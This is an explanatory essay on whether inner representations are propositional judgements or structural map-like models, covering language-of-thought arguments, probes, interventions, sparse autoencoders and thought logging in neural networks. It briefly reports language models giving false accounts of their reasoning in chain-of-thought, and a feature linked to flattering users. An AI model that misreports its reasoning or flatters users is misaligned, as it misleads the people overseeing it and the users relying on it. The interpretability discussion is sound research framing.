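# Inner Representations as Judgements or as Structural Models Used as Tools

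## What it means for an inner state to represent something

In philosophy, psychology and computer science, a representation is an internal state or structure that stands for something and that a system uses in that role. A rat running a maze for food seems to have something in its brain that stands for the maze, and a self-driving car has something in its software that stands for the road signs ahead. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) start from cases like these in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They decline to give a single definition, partly because researchers in different fields want the word for different purposes and partly because the reviewers might not all accept the same one.

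There is also a dispute about what kind of thing a representation is. On one view, it is like a judgement, in that it commits the system to something being the case and is true or false. On the other, it is like a map or a scale model. It is an internal structure that shares the arrangement of some part of the world, above all its causes and effects, and the system works on it in place of the real thing to predict and act. Both views compare representations to ordinary objects outside the head, so it helps to look at those first.

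### A sentence and a map

If a town's bridge is north of its railway station, someone can record this by writing "the bridge is north of the station", or by drawing a map, with north at the top, on which the mark for the bridge is directly above the mark for the station.

The *vehicle* is the physical item that does the representing. Here it is ink on paper, shaped into letters or a street plan; in a brain it would be a pattern of firing cells. The *content* is what the vehicle represents about the town, here that the bridge lies north of the station. The *target* is the thing that someone uses the representation to deal with on a given occasion, here the town. The content is usually about the target, but a visitor with an accurate map of the wrong town still gets lost. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, takes the notion of a target from the philosopher Robert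 Cummins and points out that a map only helps someone who knows which place it is a map of.

The sentence and the map share some content, but the map has far more of it. The sentence expresses one proposition, a content that can be true or false. A map with ten landmarks shows a direction and a distance for each of forty-five pairs, and an eleventh landmark adds ten more pairs. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that a map shows such relations directly and all together. If the map were analyzed as a long list of sentences, each placing one thing at one spot, a reader would have to infer whether the post office is closer to the park than to the grocery store from separate entries and some general facts about coordinates. Camp grants that this sort of analysis gets the conditions under which many maps are true roughly right.

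This abundance also limits what a map can express. A map that shows the bridge north of the station must also place it at some distance from the station and in some direction from everything else on the sheet. The sentence "The bridge is north of the station" leaves all that open. In Camp's example, a sentence can say merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, but a map can't, because placing a mark on a map always means that the thing is at that location.

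The sentence is also either true or false, while a map is accurate to a degree, and how accurate it needs to be depends on the job. Williams imagines a route sketched on a napkin that gets most of the town wrong but still lets a visiting friend find the cathedral. The napkin is on a continuum with professional street maps, and he sees no point on it at which maps stop being false and become true. This contrast is probably a little too neat. Camp notes that people do call maps true or false, usually with some purpose in mind and often with only part of the map in view, and that it is natural to call a long book more or less accurate. Still, a single short sentence doesn't allow for degrees of accuracy in the way a street plan does.

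The last difference matters most for what follows. The sentence "the bridge is north of the station" makes an assertion when it is written in a guidebook, but a map asserts nothing until someone uses it. Camp describes the head of a chain of drugstores who draws a plan of where toothbrushes, cosmetics and soda should go and sends it to the staff as an order. Once they have filled the shelves, the same plan, unchanged, can go to customers as a guide. If the shop doesn't match the plan, the staff have made a mistake when the plan is an order, but the plan is wrong when it is a guide.

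A sentence, like a map, can be used without asserting anything, as when an actor speaks one on stage. But a sentence expresses a single proposition that can be asserted, while a map leaves its user to pick one out. A judgement, in the sense used here, is a state in which the system already takes some proposition to be true. Belief is the everyday example, and philosophers class it with desire, fear and similar states as "propositional attitudes".

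### Three questions about any representation

Williams separates three questions: what makes a state a representation, what fixes its content, and what form it has. Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them.

On the most permissive view, a state represents anything it reliably varies with. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's heart rate would then represent how excited they are. Many researchers accept this notion, and neuroscientists commonly describe cells that respond to edges as representing edges. Williams thinks it is too permissive. Parts of the immune system respond selectively to particular inputs, and have the function of doing so, yet it seems odd to say they have representations. If selective response were enough, every conceivable cognitive system would have representations, and the claim that minds use them would be trivial. He proposes that an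 inner representation must do the kind of job that maps and sentences do in public life, where someone consults one thing in order to deal with another.

Baker and colleagues accept three notions of representation, each suited to a different kind of research: states that carry information, states that carry relevant information in a form some user could exploit, and states that a system actually uses. That seems right about research, but the dispute over judgements and models concerns the third notion, because a commitment that guided nothing would hardly be a commitment, and a map that nobody consulted would not be serving as a map.

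Even if a state is a representation, we still need to explain why it represents one thing and not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses the example of cats. What makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things? Correlation alone cannot settle this, because one state can correlate with several things. According to Baker and colleagues, a single cell in the visual cortex responds equally to an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a fragment of texture. Error is also hard to explain. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a state in a frog's brain that flies cause and that bees sometimes cause too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never be wrong. The usual solution is to say that a state represents what evolution or learning gave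 it the function of responding to.

The question of form, or format, is how the vehicle is put together and which operations that makes easy. A map and a list of sentences might hold the same facts about a town, but the map makes it much easier to find a short route. Philosophers have long disagreed about which format thoughts have. Williams lists Aristotle, Locke and Berkeley among those who compared thoughts to pictures, and Hobbes, Leibniz and Kant among those who compared them to words or mathematical symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* makes a similar distinction between states that represent the way expressions of a language do and states that represent the way drawings, maps or photographs do.

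Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Researchers have known for decades that cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and drive the frog's strike at its prey. So there is a good case that the frog has a representation and uses it. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about what exactly the cells represent and in what format.

The choice between judgements and models is partly a question about format. *Mapping content*, an article on the "cognitive maps" mammals use to navigate, argues that these maps probably have a different structure from beliefs and desires. But the two views also disagree about what a representation does, since a judgement commits the system to something being true, while a model is a tool for the system to use. Ordinary ways of talking make this easy to miss. Camp complained in an earlier paper, *Thinking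 with maps*, that philosophers tend to sort mental states by the sentences they use to ascribe them. An observer may use a sentence to say that a rat believes the food is to the left, but this doesn't show whether the state inside the rat resembles a sentence.

### How a neural network computes

The same questions arise for artificial neural networks, and here investigators can record every number inside the system. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

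$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$

Suppose a unit receives 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −3. The total is 1 − 3 = −2. A common choice of $f$ turns negative totals into zero, so this unit passes on 0. The next layer does the same kind of calculation on the numbers it receives, and so on to the output.

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. As Millière and Buckner explain, the algorithm measures the network's error on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text.

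The *activations* are the values that the network's units have while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Something like a lasting map of a town would therefore have to be in the weights, and it would be visible in how the weights arrange the activations across many inputs. The activations at a given moment contain the network's interpretation of the sentence it is processing.

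If a layer had three units with activations 0.2, 1.7 and 0, those numbers could be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A real layer may have thousands of units, so its state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, called the *activation space*. Distance and direction still make sense there, so one can ask which inputs produce nearby points or what changes as the point moves in a given direction. Researchers describe what activations represent in terms of single units ("neurons") or "features", which are often directions in this space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, introduces both as basic units of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* observes that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a representation. Citing David Chalmers, it adds that loose talk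 of features hides how many different kinds of content a network might have.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that an investigator trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. A language model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To investigate whether the model represents the subject as plural, the investigator runs many sentences through it, records the activations at some layer, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about number.

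Probes are usually simple. A linear probe, for example, looks for a flat boundary in activation space with the singular cases on one side and the plural ones on the other. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that this restriction keeps the result from being trivial. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could work out the property for itself. The signals leaving the eye already carry information about which object someone is looking at, in the sense that the rest of the visual system can extract it, but few people would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

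Even a simple probe that works perfectly shows only that an outside reader can recover a property, not that the network's own later layers do. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, the probe does not interact with the network. Suppose a unit is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, but its outgoing weights are all zero. A probe could read grammatical number from the unit without error, yet the unit would have no effect on anything the network does. Real cases are less clear. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to sort images into categories, where a linear probe can read the object's pose from the middle layers. The network may use pose to work out the category, or pose may be a by-product, and decoding can't show which.

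An *intervention* is a change that the investigator makes to the activations or weights to see the effect on later processing. In the grammatical case, the investigator removes the information about number, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and checks the verbs. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner take this result as strong evidence that the model had been using the information. They also describe a more delicate test, in which the investigator finds a sentence with a singular subject on which the model wrongly produces a plural verb. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, the investigator shifts them to the singular side. If the model then produces the correct verb, that is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject and that this caused its mistake.

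### Two searches in the same activations

A switch would be enough to represent grammatical number, which has two values. A town's layout is a harder case. Suppose a language model has learned a town's streets from text and answers questions about them fairly well. An investigator who expects judgements will look for a state that takes one value when the network is committed to the bridge being north of the station and another when it is committed to the opposite. If she finds one, she will flip it and expect changes in the answers that depend on that proposition. An investigator who expects a structural model will record the activations for the bridge, the station, the church and the market, and check whether the distances and directions among those points match the ones in the town. He will then shift the point for the bridge and expect many answers to change together, such as its bearing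 from the church and the length of the walk from the market, by about as much as they would if the bridge were moved on a map.

Each investigator could find what the other is looking for and mistake it for their own target. Suppose the network has only a map, with positions laid out along directions in activation space. A linear probe could then determine whether the bridge is north of the station by computing the difference between two coordinates. The first investigator's probe would succeed, and she might report a judgement when the network has made no such judgement. Conversely, a network with a long list of separate judgements about pairs of landmarks could answer most questions about the layout correctly, and from its answers alone it would look as though it had a map.

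## The case for representations as judgements

The investigator who looked for judgements about the bridge was relying on an influential picture of the mind. Williams calls it the "Fodorian model", after Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived the old idea that people think in an inner language. It combines three ideas, about attitudes, meaning and computation, and someone could accept one without the others. Even Fodor had strong doubts that all three were true.

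### The Fodorian model

The first idea is that beliefs and desires are real states inside a person, and that each is an attitude to a proposition. We might explain why Mary walked to the refrigerator by saying that she believed there was orange juice in it and wanted to drink some. On Fodor's account, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Mary believes that there is juice in the refrigerator if and only if she has an inner representation with that meaning and her mind uses it in the way that makes it a belief. For instance, she draws conclusions from it, and it combines with her desires to produce actions. Philosophers often picture this as a sentence in a "belief box". The same sentence in her "desire box" would make her want there to be juice in the refrigerator.

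The main argument that these states are real is that people predict each other very well by ascribing them, and have no other way to make sense of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental representation also reports Paul Churchland's reply that everyday psychology is a theory with a long record of failure and should be abandoned, as alchemy was.

Daniel Dennett raised a more specific problem, using the example of a chess program. A programmer had told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, but nothing inside the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations a system works on from the rules by which it works on them. The program represents positions on the board, and its rules lead it to bring the queen out early. He made a similar concession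 about the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. He claimed an inner sentence only for beliefs that a person actually uses in reasoning. These answers seem fair, but they add to Camp's doubts about inferring an inner sentence from the belief that an observer ascribes.

The second idea is Donald Davidson's account of meaning. Building on work by the logician Alfred Tarski, he proposed that the meaning of a declarative sentence is the condition under which it is true, and that this condition depends on what the parts of the sentence refer to. "The bridge is north of the station" is true if and only if the thing that "the bridge" refers to is north of the thing that "the station" refers to. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. On the Fodorian model, sentences in the head get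 their meanings in the same way.

Defenders of the model still have to explain how the inner words refer to anything. English words presumably refer because of conventions and what speakers have in mind, but Williams points out that this explanation can't work for the contents of the mind itself. Most defenders instead say that an inner word refers to whatever causes it in the right way, but nobody has explained what the right way is without running into serious problems.

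The third idea is that thinking is computation over these inner sentences. Someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale will conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. A machine could reach the same conclusion by writing down "x is an L" whenever it has two sentences of the form "Ks are Ls" and "x is a K". It would only have to recognise the shapes of the symbols, without knowing anything about whales. If the programmer chooses the rules well, true premises will always produce true conclusions. Fodor thought this explained how a purely physical thing could be rational.

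A common worry is that if the rules of mental computation respond only to the shapes of inner symbols, the symbols' meanings can't help explain behavior. But if a woman intends to go to the grocery store, the fact that her intention is about the grocery store and not the post office seems to help explain where she goes. Some philosophers therefore hold that mental computation is sensitive to meaning as well as shape.

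### What inner sentences would explain

People constantly think things they have never thought before, and there seems to be no longest thought. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory. A finite set of inner words and rules for combining them would explain how a finite brain can do this. It would also explain why people who can think one thought can think others related to it. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the two thoughts would have the same parts in a different arrangement.

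In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionist networks. They accepted that an engineer could build a network capable of both thoughts. But the engineer could just as easily build one capable of only the first, so the fact that a mind is a network can't explain why the minds we know about always have both. They thought that any kind of network that did guarantee both would just be a classical system implemented in units and weights. Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others replied that a pattern of activation can encode the parts of a thought so that later processing can use them, even though the parts aren't laid out side by side like words in a sentence.

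However that dispute is resolved, the argument doesn't favour sentences over maps. Anyone who can draw the bridge north of the station can also draw the station north of the bridge, and can keep adding landmarks as long as there is room. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend a language of thought but accept that maps arguably combine their parts systematically too.

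A better test is a logically complex belief, such as the belief that if Plácido Domingo doesn't sing, then either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled. It is hard to see how anyone could draw a map of that. A language needs only one word each for "not" and "or", but a map has no way to express them. Those words also make valid inference possible. If Ann believes that her keys are in the kitchen or in the car, and then finds that they aren't in the kitchen, she can conclude that they are in the car. The rule she follows (from "A or B" and "not A", infer B) works whatever A and B are about, and it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

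Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, adds that thoughts are more finely divided than the situations they describe. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, yet a child could believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles. This isn't surprising if the two beliefs are different inner sentences, whereas a drawing of the triangle would show both facts at once.

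Judgements also have clear conditions for error. The judgement that the bridge is north of the station is false if the bridge isn't north of the station, whatever the rest of the town is like. If a visitor discovers that the bridge is to the south, she knows which judgement to give up. She may also notice that two of her judgements contradict each other before she knows which one is wrong. It is much less clear when the napkin map has failed. This advantage depends on the judgement having a definite content, and the frog that may represent "fly" or "fly or bee" shows that this is not guaranteed.

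The last argument comes from action. Mary goes to the refrigerator because she wants juice and believes there is some in it, and neither state would be enough by itself. If she had believed that the juice was in the pantry, she would have gone there, and if she had wanted coffee, the belief about juice would have made no difference. What she believes is in the refrigerator has to be what she wants to drink, so the belief and the desire must have something in common. Inner sentences that share the word "juice" would provide this. They would also explain what Rey calls the promiscuity of attitudes, if this means that people can believe, want, fear or suppose the same thing.

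### Recent evidence for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue from experiments that some mental representations are language-like, though they accept that minds also contain images, maps and associations. They consider the language-of-thought hypothesis the best available theory, a weaker claim than that of Fodor's supporters, who used to call it the only one.

"The Best Game in Town" lists six properties that make a representation language-like. It has separate parts, so someone can delete "pink" from "pink square" and leave "square". In a picture, the same patch shows both the pink and the square. The parts stay the same when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A predicate combines with a subject to make something true or false. There are logical words like "not" and "or". The representations take part in automatic inferences,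 and they can be abstract, so that one could stand for a bottle of no particular shape or colour. None of these properties is strictly necessary, but the paper predicts that a system with some of them is more likely to have the others.

Some of the evidence comes from a study in which Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught participants made-up words defined by logical rules. A "wudsy", for example, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. They then compared how people learned with how various computer models did. Models that relied on similarity to earlier examples matched people's learning poorly. Models with a single built-in logical operation matched it better, and those with a full set ("and", "or", "not", "if") better still. The best models also had "all" and "some".

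In another study, participants had to find the odd one out in a group of geometrical shapes. The participants were French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults who had no formal schooling and no words for the shapes. A model that described each shape as a list of properties matched their performance better than several neural networks did.

Studies of vision also provide evidence. People following several moving objects can keep track of them after losing track of their colours. In memory tasks, they forget an object's colour and its orientation independently, and sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another. These findings suggest that the visual system represents objects and their features as separate parts, which it can combine in different ways. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no studies that have looked for logical words in these representations, so the evidence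 from vision so far supports only some of the six properties.

Logical inference is harder to establish in creatures without language. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one of them is empty. An infant or an ape that goes to the other cup may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", or it may just be avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of containing one. Even here, researchers disagree about whether success requires logic or only an ability to imagine where the reward could be. Estimates of when children first have "not" in their thinking range from twelve months or earlier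 to as late as seventeen to nineteen months.

Adults seem to respond to logic even when they aren't trying to. When asked whether a conclusion is believable, they are slower to reject a false one if it follows from the premises, even when a second task occupies their attention.

Together, these results are good evidence that some human thinking has a language-like structure, but they are much less informative about artificial networks. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may match the symbolic models on these tasks. Such a match would not show how the transformers achieved it. As Porot and Mandelbaum note, a network could implement a language of thought or mimic its results without having one.

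### Logging what an AI system thinks

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the first part of the Fodorian model but does not require inner sentences. He defines propositional interpretability as explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, and he proposes "thought logging" as a concrete goal. A thought logger would use facts about a system's computation, including its weights and activations, and any relevant facts about its surroundings to produce a running list of what the system believes, wants, intends and supposes.

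In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log lists, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones, or letting the user search for a particular kind. In a network, he expects active judgements to be in the activations and long-standing beliefs to be in the weights. A more ambitious log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and by what mechanisms.

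The strongest reason to look for judgements in AI systems seems to be that we need to know a system's attitudes, and not just which concepts are active in it, to tell whether it is safe or fair. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the proposition isn't enough. A system that represents a certain group as often being denied loans may have noticed an injustice, have the injustice as its goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. This reason for looking for judgements applies however the system stores them.

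Chalmers says that the project requires no language of thought. His "generalized propositional attitudes" include those of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. They also include attitudes involving maps. Chalmers counts a mouse with a map-like representation of its surroundings as endorsing a spatial structure, even if no list of sentences would capture that structure naturally. (One could instead say that the mouse uses its map to make judgements.) But if endorsing a map is enough for an attitude, a successful thought log would not show that the network contains judgements and no models. Chalmers also says that what such a map represents can be true or false, which is hard to reconcile with maps being more or less accurate.

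One objection to this project is that propositions may be the wrong unit for describing what a network does. Williams argues that the brain's predictive models involve many variables connected by probabilities, and that their contents are unlikely to match the concepts that ordinary words express. He also notes that scientists introduced these models to explain things that talk of beliefs doesn't cover, such as how the brain copes with delays in its signals. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude categories and expects researchers to replace them with better ones. But he thinks an explanation that mentions only the algorithm would be hard for people to follow and would leave out the system's reasons for acting.

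Both may be right, because a description can be true and useful without matching the steps of the process it describes. Suppose one activation in a network rises and falls smoothly with the temperature of a room. Someone could record it as a series of statements, such as "it is 21.3 degrees" and then "it is 21.4 degrees", and every entry might be correct. The network would still be using a continuous quantity, not a series of separate statements. This difference matters little for finding out whether the system represents the room as too hot, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the system will behave at a temperature it has not encountered.

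### How close existing methods come

Chalmers doesn't think any current method can produce a thought log, though several could contribute to one. Probes can already read off whole propositions in simple settings. Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network short texts about a miniature world and trained probes to tell whether, for example, the key was in the chest. In a study by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, one probe detected people's names, another detected countries, and a third matched names to countries. Together they yielded propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers likes this approach because it builds propositions out of parts, so each proposition doesn't need its own probe. But training a probe requires examples for which the experimenter already knows the truth, and these are much harder to get outside a miniature world. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals,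 since the experimenter would need an independent way to know the system's goals. Experiments with probes for truth in general, and attempts to implant beliefs, are likewise mostly about belief-like states.

A sparse autoencoder does not need such labels. It is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, where almost all units must be zero at once. In 2024 researchers applied one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest version had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at once. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model keep bringing up the bridge.

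For Chalmers, the great advantage of this method is that it can find things nobody thought to look for, as a thought log would have to. But it mostly finds concepts. There can't be a separate unit for every proposition, so we would still need a way to show how *Australia* and *hot* combine into the thought that Australia is hot. It is also unclear whether the method captures goals or probabilities. Some units may not stand for concepts at all. For example, a unit that is active when the model flatters its user may reflect a tendency to flatter, without the model representing flattery.

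Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. These chains of thought are already in sentences, and may even mention goals and probabilities. If they were accurate, they would be very close to a thought log. Chalmers's main concern is that they are often inaccurate, and he cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave false accounts of why they reached their answers. A chain of thought is also likely to leave out a lot, and it offers little help with a system that doesn't reason this way.

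Chalmers's most general hope rests on psychosemantics, the attempt to say what gives a mental state its content. With a complete psychosemantic theory and full knowledge of a system's computation and surroundings, one should in principle be able to work out the system's attitudes, though he allows that some facts about what a computation will do may be unknowable. No complete theory exists. Most candidates appeal to the information a state carries, the way the system uses the state, or both. Roughly, probes measure the information and interventions test the use. Chalmers thinks theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition and democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better, but often don't settle exactly what a state represents.

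### When more than one log fits

This last problem could be serious for thought logging. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an old argument from W. V. Quine and Davidson to Chalmers's proposal. If a system's attitudes are just those assigned by the interpretation that makes best sense of it, several incompatible interpretations may fit equally well. There would then be no single correct log, and what the logger recorded would depend partly on its builders' choices. Dennett accepts a similar conclusion about people. He thinks that if two quite different sets of beliefs and desires explain someone's behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which set the person has.

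For example, suppose an AI agent that looks after a building inspects the wiring whenever the expected loss from a fire is greater than 5, the cost of an inspection. It inspects today. It might think the probability of a fire is 0.01 and count a fire as a loss of 1,000, or it might think the probability is 0.1 and count a fire as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10 in both cases, so the agent would inspect the wiring either way, even though its beliefs and values would be very different.

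More evidence from behaviour would help here. If the agent could bet a small sum on whether there will be a fire, the odds it accepted would separate the two explanations. But Quine and Davidson claim that some rival interpretations would survive every such test. Looking inside the agent could help more. In 1974, David Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs and desires from them, whereas Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. Nobody has such knowledge of a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly all of it for an AI system. If one activation in the agent rose and fell with the actual risk of fire while another stayed fixed and multiplied it, that would be a good reason to call the first a probability and the second a value. But training may have required only the product, in which case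 the network might compute the expected loss directly and nothing inside it would decide between the two explanations.

The objection is strongest against the view that attitudes are nothing more than the best interpretation of behaviour, and Chalmers isn't committed to that view. An investigator who can link an internal state to a condition in the world has evidence about belief that doesn't depend on making the system look rational. Goals are harder to identify, because a goal need not correlate with anything that is already true. Investigators have to infer goals largely from what the system does and from assumptions about what it believes, so rival interpretations are most likely to survive for goals. Goals are also the attitudes that someone checking whether a system is safe would most want to see in the log.

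## The case for representations as structural models used as tools

An agent that looks after a building might have no separate states for beliefs and goals, yet still contain a model that behaves enough like the building to show what a fire would do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that brains contain working models of this sort.

### Craik's small-scale model

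An engineer normally calculates whether a bridge will carry a train before building it. Craik divides this kind of thinking into three steps. The engineer first translates the bridge and its load into numbers or other symbols. She then works on these symbols to derive new ones. Finally, she translates the result back, either by building the bridge to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true. Working with symbols gives her much the same answer as building the bridge and sending a train over it would have.

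Some machines go through the same steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys and levers to combine oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely matched the rise and fall of the water at a given place. It looked nothing like the sea, but for Craik a model is any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". By this he means only that the system works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time.

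A liner resembles a toy boat as much as the toy boat resembles the liner, so similarity can't explain why the toy boat is the model and not the reverse. Craik says that the only logical distinction between a model and the thing it models lies in "cheapness, speed, and convenience". The designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a small boat in a tank, but it would be impractical to test toy boat designs on a liner. Craik also expects every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates and so must have some properties that the process lacks, or lack some that the process has.

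He then suggests that the brain works the same way. The senses translate outside events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns interact to produce others, and the results drive the muscles. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out several actions, choose the best, and prepare for danger. A model that left out the animal's own actions would show only what was going to happen anyway, so it couldn't help the animal choose what to do.

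A brain also has an advantage over most physical models because it only has to produce patterns of activity, not new objects. If someone tried to find out whether the whole numbers go on forever by piling up bricks, the pile would fall over or the bricks would run out. These difficulties have nothing to do with numbers, and Craik thinks a nervous system mostly avoids them.

Craik explicitly denies that propositions are the essential feature of thought. But his "symbols" include words and numbers, so he isn't opposing maps to sentences as later philosophers do. He even treats logic as a kind of modelling. Suppose three neural patterns stand for A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Craik says that they can't all stay active together, and that inconsistency consists in this kind of clash. This only hints at a mechanism, because it doesn't explain how a pattern of activity could come to mean "not" or "if",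 the words that were hard to represent with maps.

Craik admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. He argued that modelling is the only method of prediction familiar from the physical sciences, and that the nervous system seems to have the mechanical resources for it. This is a good reason to look for models in the brain, but so far only a weak reason to believe they exist.

### The brain as engineer, scientist or regulator

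Many psychologists at the time rejected inner representations. One objection was that a representation needs an interpreter, and an interpreter inside the head would have to be as intelligent as the person whose behaviour they were trying to explain. Williams thinks the analogy with machines answers this objection. The pulleys of a tide predictor produce the right result because their motions match the tide's, and no part of the machine has to understand what a tide is.

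Williams also asks what the brain's models are for. In an earlier article, he argued that the brain, as Craik describes it, is more like an engineer than an ideal scientist. It models the world for practical purposes, and only as accurately as those purposes require. Williams traces the scientist metaphor to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. In that metaphor, the brain infers the hidden state of the world from the evidence of the senses, and its only aim is accuracy.

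He later gave up the comparison because most engineers build things, and nothing in the brain obviously corresponds to that. He now prefers a description from Craik's own later work, in which the brain is a regulator. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and acts to reduce the difference. In the same way, an animal has to keep its body temperature, blood oxygen and so on within limits, and it often has to do this by acting on its surroundings, for instance by opening a window when the room is too hot. Craik, who worked on military control systems during the Second World War, thought that a model could help by running ahead of events that are too fast for the brain to follow. (A gunner who aims at where the aircraft is now will miss it.)

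The cases of the engineer and the regulator both imply that when a model is used to control something, a simplified or even distorted model may be better than a more faithful one that takes longer to use.

### Structure-preserving maps

Craik's phrase "similar relation-structure" needs a more exact definition. Let $V$ be a set of internal items, such as activations, and let $O$ be a set of external items, such as towns. Let $f$ pair each internal item with an external one. Suppose $R$ is a relation among the internal items and $S$ is a relation among the external ones. Then $f$ is a *structure-preserving map* for these two relations if, for every $x$ and $y$ in $V$,

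$R(x,y) \Rightarrow S(f(x),f(y))$

So whenever two internal items stand in the first relation, their external partners stand in the second. The definition extends to relations among three or more items, such as "$x$ is closer to $y$ than to $z$". If the pairing is also one-to-one and covers all of $O$, and the implication holds in both directions, the pairing is an isomorphism, the strictest kind of match.

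A useful model rarely needs to be that strict. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adopts a weaker definition from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie that requires a one-to-one match for only some of the items and some of the relations. This allows for sketchy models like the napkin map, but it also makes matches very easy to find, so a match alone can't be enough for representation.

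Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 60 along a road that runs east from A, and a network codes them with the activations 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A smaller activation corresponds to a town further west, and each difference of 0.1 corresponds to 10 kilometres of road. A planner can therefore find the town nearest to A by searching for the code nearest to 0.0, which is 0.1, and send the car to B.

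Suppose a fault swaps the codes of B and C, so that B's code is 0.3 and C's is 0.1. The effects on the six pairs of towns are as follows.

| Pair | Road distance | Difference in codes before | Difference in codes after | Order still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 km | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |
| A and C | 30 km | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes |
| A and D | 60 km | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| B and C | 20 km | 0.2 | 0.2 | no |
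| B and D | 50 km | 0.5 | 0.3 | yes |
| C and D | 30 km | 0.3 | 0.5 | yes |

Five of the six order relations still hold. But the planner looks for the code nearest to 0.0, so it now picks C, and the car drives 30 kilometres instead of 10.

The damaged model orders five of the six pairs of towns correctly, but calling it five-sixths accurate would be misleading, because only two of the six distances are still right. One of those two is the distance between B and C, the pair in the wrong order. The planner can still find the town furthest from A, which is D, but it now fails to find the nearest neighbour of any of the four towns. So how much an inaccuracy matters depends on which relations the task uses.

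The planner can also fail when all the order relations are correct. Suppose we undo the swap and change only B's code, from 0.1 to 0.2. All six order relations hold, and the planner still finds that B is the nearest town to A. But it wrongly picks C instead of A as the nearest town to B, because C's code (0.3) is closer to 0.2 than A's code (0.0) is.

In each case the structure of the codes explains both the successes and the failures. Someone who knows the four codes and the planner's procedure can predict which trips will go wrong and by how much. With a list of separate judgements, there would be no reason to expect these errors to occur together.

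### Showing that a state does a representation's job

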